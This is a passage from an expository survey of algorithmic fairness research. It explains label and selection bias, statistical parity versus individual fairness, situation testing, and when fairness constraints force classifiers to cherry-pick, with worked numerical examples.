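The framework requires a choice between two assumptions about the fair world. One is statistical parity. The other, called "We're All Equal", is that people with the same attributes have the same chance of a positive label, whatever their group. This allows unequal acceptance rates if, for example, more men than women have the relevant degree. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, whose earlier framework inspired this one, had used the name differently, to mean that the groups do not differ in the underlying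 qualities that matter, so observed differences come from bias. Their version is closer to statistical parity.

The framework also requires an assumption about the bias, and Favier and colleagues studied two types:

- **Label bias** gives some people a label they did not deserve. In their example, an American healthcare algorithm used the cost of past care to represent patients' needs. Less money had been spent on Black patients with the same needs, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.
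- **Selection bias** makes the people in the data unrepresentative. The Dutch tax administration relied heavily on tips from citizens in its data on fraud in childcare benefits. If citizens were quicker to report foreigners, the data would contain too many foreign fraudsters and too few Dutch ones.

In both cases they assumed that the bias depends only on a person's group and true label, which is a considerable simplification. Label bias then changes the acceptance rate of people with given attributes to

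recorded rate = k × fair rate + f × (1 − fair rate),

where k is the proportion of deserved positive labels that survive and f is the proportion of deserved negative labels that become positive. Selection bias changes the odds of a positive label, meaning the number of positives for each negative:

recorded odds = fair odds × (chance that a positive case enters the data / chance that a negative case does).

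### How equal rates can do harm

Calders used a small example in the keynote to show why the type of bias matters. Each person in the example has an attribute with the value e, h or l, and a plus sign marks a positive label.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Fair population | e+, h+, h−, h− | e+, h+, h−, l− |
| Positive labels | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Biased sample | e+, h+, h− | e+, h−, l− |
| Positive labels | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

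The population is fair under statistical parity. One unsuccessful woman and one successful man are missing from the sample, perhaps because they never applied, so women appear to have an advantage of 33 percentage points. A data scientist who believes in equal rates will require the classifier to accept men and women in the sample equally often. The classifier must then reject a woman who deserves acceptance or accept a man who does not. Calders called this a logical error, because assuming that sex and the label are independent in the fair world does not imply that sex and the prediction should be independent in a distorted sample.

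Favier and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose statistical parity holds in the fair world, but successful people are over-represented in the data for only one group. Then the fair model will not have a score of zero on those data, however large the sample, unless the attributes reveal nothing about the label. In the keynote example, the fair model gives women with value h a one in three chance of success and men with value h a one in two chance. Everyone with value e has a chance of 1, and everyone with value l has a chance of 0. The average is 50% for both sexes in the population, but in the sample it is 56% for women and 50% for men. Forcing the sample averages to be equal moves the model away from the fair one.

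Label bias does not cause this problem because it leaves the mix of attributes in each group unchanged. A fair model therefore has the same score on the biased data as in the fair world. If the fair world satisfies statistical parity, it is reasonable to aim for a score of zero.

This theory explains some earlier simulations by Wick and colleagues (2019). They generated fair data, added increasing amounts of label or selection bias, trained several models on the biased data and tested them on fair data. Fairer models were also more accurate on the fair data, contrary to the usual trade-off. But under selection bias, the methods that enforced equal rates on the biased data overcorrected and favoured the wrong group. The exception was a model that measured its discrimination on a separate, unbiased and unlabelled sample of people.

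The theory also shows that reweighing, Calders' own earlier method, is the exact inverse of one form of selection bias. It does not undo label bias, although prejudiced hiring was one of the problems that motivated it. In the simulations by Wick and colleagues, reweighing behaved as the theory predicts. In later simulations by Favier and colleagues, however, it did poorly even against selection bias. They could not explain this, but guessed that their random forest, a combination of many decision trees, responds weakly to weights.

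### Which bias was it?

The right correction therefore depends on what went wrong, and the data may not settle that. Favier and colleagues gave an invented example with 100 job candidates:

| Degree | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 (100%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| All | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

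Taken at face value, these data cannot be the result of label bias distorting equal hiring rates for men and women. Every man with a doctorate was hired and no man with a bachelor's degree was, so none of the men's labels can have been randomly changed. The fair rate would therefore have to be 71% for both sexes. Since 67% of the women with doctorates were hired, at least two-thirds of the women's deserved positive labels must have been kept. The fair rate for women is then at most 41%, which contradicts the 71%.

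Label bias does fit the other assumption, that candidates with the same degree deserve the same chance. At every degree level, women were hired at two-thirds the men's rate, as if prejudice had kept a third of the deserving women from being hired. In that case, a fair employer would have hired 41% of the women and 71% of the men, and the remaining gap would come from differences in their degrees.

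But selection bias is another possible explanation, and no dataset can rule it out. Favier and colleagues proved that selection bias can produce any pattern of labels from a world with equal hiring rates. So the fair gap between men and women in this example may be 30 points or zero, depending on an assumption that nobody can check against the table. In the keynote, Calders concluded that a purely technological solution is impossible and that people have to supply assumptions about both the ideal world and the bias.

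Correcting for either bias changes the scores within each group but not the order of the people in it, so the corrected decisions amount to a separate cut-off for each group, like those of 2012. Favier and colleagues acknowledged that without further information, nobody can determine which cut-offs are fair.

### Tests with fair labels

Simulations can include fair labels because researchers invent them, but real datasets rarely have any. In 2023, Lenders and Calders made a dataset with fair labels. They started from real records of students at Portuguese secondary schools, which list habits and exam results, then asked people to predict from the descriptions who would pass. The researchers primed these people with stereotypes, and the predictions were biased against boys.

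Each of the 856 students therefore has a fair label, which is the actual result, and a biased label. In *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, a doctoral thesis that Calders co-supervised, Lenders (2024) explained that the purpose of having both is to train a model on the biased labels and measure how well it predicts the fair ones.

*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet et al., 2025) used this dataset to test a method that makes assumptions about bias explicit. The user writes the assumptions as logical rules with probabilities, for example that 10% of the people in poor neighbourhoods who could repay a loan are refused one. A neural network predicts the fair label, the rules convert this into a prediction of the biased label, and training compares that prediction with the recorded label. To make predictions about new people, the user drops the rules and keeps the network.

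On the student data, this method predicted the fair labels better than the alternatives, which included massaging. When Adriaensen and colleagues scored the same models against the biased labels, the alternatives wrongly appeared better. This directly supports Calders' later view, because the usual way of measuring accuracy would have led a user to choose a worse model.

The method depends on knowing roughly how strong the bias is. In simulations with a true bias probability of 30%, small errors in the assumed value did little harm, but large ones reduced accuracy. Learning the bias and the classifier together from biased data does not work, because several combinations of the two fit the data equally well and some are unfair. The hidden-label model of 2010 faced a similar difficulty. Adriaensen and colleagues propose estimating the bias from a small set of people for whom both labels are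 available. An employer or bank would first have to collect this data.

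## Are equal acceptance rates enough? Dwork et al.'s objection and Calders' later answer

Suppose ten men and ten women apply to a college with ten places. The best woman is as good as the best man, the second-best woman is as good as the second-best man, and so on. The college accepts the five best men and the five worst women. Half of each group gets in, so the discrimination score is zero, even though the college rejects the five best women.

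In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues argued that statistical parity permits outcomes that are "blatantly unfair" to individuals. They criticised the condition in general and did not cite Calders. They shared his view that ignoring the sensitive attribute does not work, because other data can reveal it. They wrote that deleting the fields for sex and sexual interest from a Facebook profile would hardly hide that a man is gay, since an informal study had predicted this from the preferences of his male friends.

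### Three ways to choose the wrong people

An organisation can choose badly out of ignorance. Suppose a minority group steers its most talented students towards engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while the majority does the reverse. An employer who knows only the majority's habits looks for applicants with a background in economics and hires the same proportion of each group. The employer ends up with the majority's best people but the minority's weaker ones. The employer would have avoided this mistake by knowing who belongs to which group.

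An organisation can also deliberately accept unqualified members of a group and later cite their poor results as a reason to accept fewer. Dwork and colleagues called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They had heard of a milder version in hiring, where auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates but pay less attention to whether it invites the strongest ones.

In their remaining example, an advertiser shows an advert to equal proportions of two groups, but chooses people from one group who are likely to be interested and people from the other who are unlikely to be. Almost all the clicks then come from the first group. Parity for a whole group also doesn't guarantee parity for part of it. An advertiser who has to treat people with HIV like everyone else could still single out those who have developed AIDS.

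### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues proposed a different requirement, now known as individual fairness: a classifier should treat people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand. It needs a metric, a function d that gives the distance between any two people, from 0 for people who are alike for the task to 1 for people who have little in common. The classifier gives each person a chance of a positive decision instead of a fixed answer. For every pair of people x and y, these chances must satisfy

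|P(positive decision | x) − P(positive decision | y)| ≤ d(x, y).

If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance, the other must have a chance between 60% and 80%. With more than two outcomes, the left side becomes half the sum of the differences in probability over all outcomes. The college in the opening example breaks the rule because the best man and the best woman are at distance 0 but have chances of 100% and 0%.

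Assigning chances matters because a sharp cut-off can accept one person and reject another who is almost identical. Most of the classifiers Calders studied can therefore break the rule. An organisation can pursue any goal within the rule's limits. Finding the chances that best serve that goal is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. A solution always exists, because giving everyone the same chance satisfies the rule.

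That last point is also a weakness. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) described a system that advises a college to reject every applicant. It treats similar people similarly, but applicants who could have succeeded have good reason to complain. The metric also measures only how similar two people are, not which of them is more able, so a college can satisfy the rule while giving more able applicants a lower chance of admission.

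### Individual fairness without equal rates

Individual fairness can leave a large gap between groups. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a metric divides people into two clusters that roughly follow their credit scores. People within a cluster are very similar, and the clusters are far apart. A population of 100 could look like this:

| | Protected group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Low-credit cluster | 9 | 9 |
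| High-credit cluster | 1 | 81 |

A lender who shows the better loan offer only to the high-credit cluster satisfies individual fairness. But only 10% of the protected group see that offer, compared with 90% of everyone else, so the discrimination score is 80 points. A hostile lender could also replace the ordinary offer to the low-credit cluster with an insulting one, which would drive away 90% of the protected group and only 10% of everyone else.

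Requiring parity as well leaves the lender almost no choice. If people in the low-credit cluster see the better offer with probability p and people in the high-credit cluster with probability q, the score is

(0.1p + 0.9q) − (0.9p + 0.1q) = 0.8 × (q − p).

A score of zero requires p = q, so the lender has to ignore credit altogether.

Dwork and colleagues proved a general result about such gaps, using the Earthmover distance. Each group is like a pile of earth spread over the possible kinds of people, and the Earthmover distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. Work here means the share of earth moved times the distance it travels under the metric. In the lending example, 80% of the protected group's pile has to move from one cluster to the other, so if the clusters are a distance of 1 apart, the Earthmover distance is 0.8.

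By the theorem, this distance is also the largest discrimination score that individual fairness allows, provided no two people are more than 1 apart. If the clusters were only 0.25 apart, the score could not exceed 20 points. Individual fairness therefore guarantees near parity only if the groups are similar under the metric.

For groups that differ a lot, Dwork et al. proposed "fair affirmative action", which requires parity, keeps the similarity rule within each group, and relaxes it between groups. The method first matches each protected person with a mix of people from the other group. The matches have to cover that group evenly and be as close as possible, and similar people must get similar matches. The method then finds the best individually fair rule for the other group and gives each protected person the average of their matches' chances of acceptance. In the college example, this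 would tend to match strong women with strong men. The separate cut-offs that Kamiran and Calders analysed are similar in that they also preserve the order within each group and let the standard differ between groups.

### Who decides which people are similar?

Dwork and colleagues said that justifying the availability of a metric was one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They expected a regulator to impose one or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. They noted that lenders already use credit scores as metrics, and colleges use combinations of grades and test scores. Some colleges add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students, which in effect adjusts the metric.

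The choice of metric therefore largely determines what counts as fair, just as Calders' fair world framework depends on an assumption about the fair world. If credit scores underestimate a group, a rule that treats people with similar scores similarly will preserve the error. Dwork and colleagues thought machine learning could help measure distances within a group, but that comparisons between groups, on which a complaint of discrimination depends, may need human insight.

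Lenders reviewed attempts to obtain a metric from people. In one, raters judge how likely each of 200 people should be to receive a positive decision. In another, they judge how similar pairs of people are. Such ratings take time, and the raters can be inconsistent or biased.

In *Learning a Fair Distance Function for Situation Testing*, Lenders and Calders (2021) learned a distance from the data instead. In situation testing, investigators send out applicants who differ only in, say, ethnicity, and compare how employers or landlords treat them. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini turned this into an algorithm in 2011. For a woman whom an employer rejected, it finds the most similar women and the most similar men in the data. In an example from *Tackling unwanted bias in AI applications* (Calders, 2021), the employer hired 25% of these women and 75% of these men, which the test counts as discrimination.

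The 2011 algorithm gives every permitted attribute the same weight, so irrelevant attributes can determine who counts as similar. Lenders and Calders used a weighted distance,

d(x, y) = √(Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the two people's values for attribute i and wᵢ is its weight. They chose weights that place people with the same label close together and people with different labels far apart, comparing women only with women and men only with men. A penalty discourages large weights.

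Separating the groups deals with proxies. Height may predict pay in a whole dataset only because men are taller and better paid. Among women alone, height would then be unrelated to pay, so two women with different labels would differ in height no more, on average, than two with the same label. Giving height a weight would incur the penalty without any benefit, so the best weight is zero. Lenders and Calders proved this for any attribute related to the label only through the sensitive attribute.

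In simulated wage data, the learned distance did better than earlier ones, especially when there were several irrelevant attributes. The evidence from real data is more limited, because nobody knows who in the Census Income data suffered discrimination. For one 44-year-old government employee with a doctorate, all ten nearest neighbours under the learned distance had a doctorate, compared with six under equal weights. But only four of the learned distance's ten neighbours worked for the government, compared with all ten under equal weights. Close matches on every attribute are hard to find when there are many attributes, so Lenders recommended leaving the final judgement to a human auditor.

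The method also assumes that an attribute means the same thing in both groups. In the example of the two cultures, it would treat finance graduates from the minority and the majority as similar, although the minority sends its less talented students into finance. Dwork and colleagues expected this kind of comparison to require human insight.

Later work used situation testing alongside group measures. Lenders, Calders and others built a classifier that withholds decisions that look unfair and passes those cases, with an explanation, to a person. The groups differed less in acceptance rates and errors among the cases it still decided. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (Iritie and Lenders, 2024) proposed a definition of fairness that uses situation testing and could serve as evidence in court. The paper linked this definition to the like-with-like comparison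 that Wachter and colleagues favour.

### Do Calders' own methods choose the wrong people?

The discrimination score allows a college to accept its five worst female applicants. Massaging would not select them, because it changes only borderline cases. If its ranker orders the applicants correctly, it promotes the strongest of the rejected women. On this point, the objection applies much more to the 2012 definition than to the methods.

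The protection depends on the quality of the ranker. Even if a naive Bayes model is given an applicant's group, it cannot learn that a finance degree is a good sign in one group and a bad one in the other, because it weighs each attribute separately. Massaging would then promote the wrong members of the minority. Massaging also corrects for only one attribute at a time, so it does little for subsets such as women from an ethnic minority. No method can protect applicants from an organisation that meets the target by deliberately choosing badly.

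### When the best solution is to cherry-pick

Favier and Calders asked in 2024 whether an organisation with no bad intentions could end up with the same result simply by optimising. They called the practice cherry-picking. A classifier cherry-picks if it may accept one person, x, and reject another from the same group, x′, even though x is less likely to deserve a positive decision.

Avoiding cherry-picking is easier to check than individual fairness because it requires only a ranking within each group, not a metric for comparing people across groups. Neither condition implies the other. A sharp cut-off never results in cherry-picking, but it can accept one of two nearly identical people and reject the other, which violates individual fairness. A college that gives abler applicants lower chances of admission is cherry-picking in both groups, yet it can still satisfy individual fairness.

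Favier and Calders studied which group conditions can force a classifier to cherry-pick. They used the mathematics of dividing a cake, treating the population as the cake and the labels as the guests.

| Condition | What must be equal across groups | Is there always a best solution without cherry-picking? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of people accepted | Yes |
| Equal opportunity | Share of deserving people accepted | Yes |
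| Equal risk | Share of undeserving people rejected | Yes |
| Predictive parity | Share of accepted people who are deserving (precision) | No |
| Equalised odds | Shares of deserving and of undeserving people accepted | No |

For the first three conditions, using a separate cut-off for each group gives one of the best solutions. Favier and Calders extended this result of Corbett-Davies and colleagues to any performance measure that never gets worse when a classifier makes more correct acceptances or more correct rejections. Statistical parity therefore allows cherry-picking, but a classifier doesn't need it to reach the best performance possible under that condition.

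Precision, the success rate among those admitted, is different. Favier and Calders' college has to equalise this rate for men and women. Suppose that two-thirds of the admitted men succeed, compared with 36 of the 40 admitted women. The college could lower the cut-off and admit 56 more women with an even chance of success, so that 64 of 96 succeed. Or it could admit 14 women who are certain to drop out, so that 36 of 54 succeed. Both options lower the women's rate to two-thirds, and a college that wants few extra students will prefer the second.

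Which option looks best depends on the costs. If each place costs the college half as much as a successful student is worth, lowering the cut-off is better. If it costs 70% as much, each group of admitted women brings a loss. The smaller group brings a smaller loss, but admitting no women would be better still.

Their general theorem covers conditions that compare groups on a measure, such as precision, that improves whenever the classifier does. Under mild assumptions, there are always some groups and some measure of performance for which every best solution cherry-picks. The theorem does not imply that this happens in every population. Favier and Calders expect it to be fairly common, because data on marginalised groups are often of lower quality, but they left open how often it happens.

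They credited the result for equalised odds to Hardt, Price and Srebro. A ROC curve shows the shares of deserving and undeserving applicants that a model accepts at every possible cut-off. Suppose one cut-off accepts 60% of deserving women and 20% of undeserving women, and another accepts 80% of deserving men and 20% of undeserving men. To match the women's figures, the college has to reject some strong men and accept weaker ones, which harms the group that the model predicts better. If the men's curve lies above the women's everywhere, the same problem arises at every cut-off, except when the college accepts everyone or no one.

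Favier and Calders concluded that practitioners should "stop viewing fairness as something to optimize for". They recommended building a classifier with well-calibrated scores, then applying a fairness policy to those scores. When scores are well calibrated, about 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 belong in the positive class.

### Same score, different people

Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, checked whom existing methods select. They trained a neural network on each of five datasets, applied seven methods for reducing bias, and compared the results. These are some of their figures for Census Income, where about 24% of people have a high income:

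| Method | Discrimination score | People accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 26.0 points | 24.7% | 80.6% |
| Learning Fair Representations | 0.5 points | 0.5% | 76.6% |
| Separate cut-offs | 0.5 points | 16.7% | 79.3% |
| Random changes to decisions | 4.6 points | 15.1% | 77.0% |
| Changes to uncertain decisions | 5.5 points | 39.3% | 72.8% |

Learning Fair Representations, which rewrites the data to hide the sensitive attribute, had the same discrimination score as separate cut-offs. But it accepted almost nobody, and it ranked people within each group almost at random. Given a woman with a high income and a woman with a low one, it scored the first higher only 50.1% of the time. The original network did so 81.1% of the time, and separate cut-offs leave the network's ranking within each group unchanged. In data on American law students, another method almost reversed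 the original ranking.

Random changes leave the network's scores as they were, but can reject someone with a very high score and accept someone from the same group with a very low one. Comparing scores can miss this harm to individuals. Goethals and colleagues did not test massaging or reweighing, so their results do not show how those methods would compare. Some reordering can also make a ranking more accurate. On Census Income, a method that adjusts the data while preserving the order of each attribute within groups slightly improved the ranking's accuracy for both sexes.

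Whether a method should change the order within a group depends on the bias. Goethals and colleagues proved that separate cut-offs can reproduce the best fair decisions only if bias has left the order within each group intact. Prejudice against women in general may leave that order intact, but prejudice against mothers would push some strong female candidates below weaker ones. Separate cut-offs for men and women would preserve that injustice, and so would using the biased scores to avoid cherry-picking. A method that reorders the women could then be fairer, even if it looks less accurate when measured against the recorded labels.
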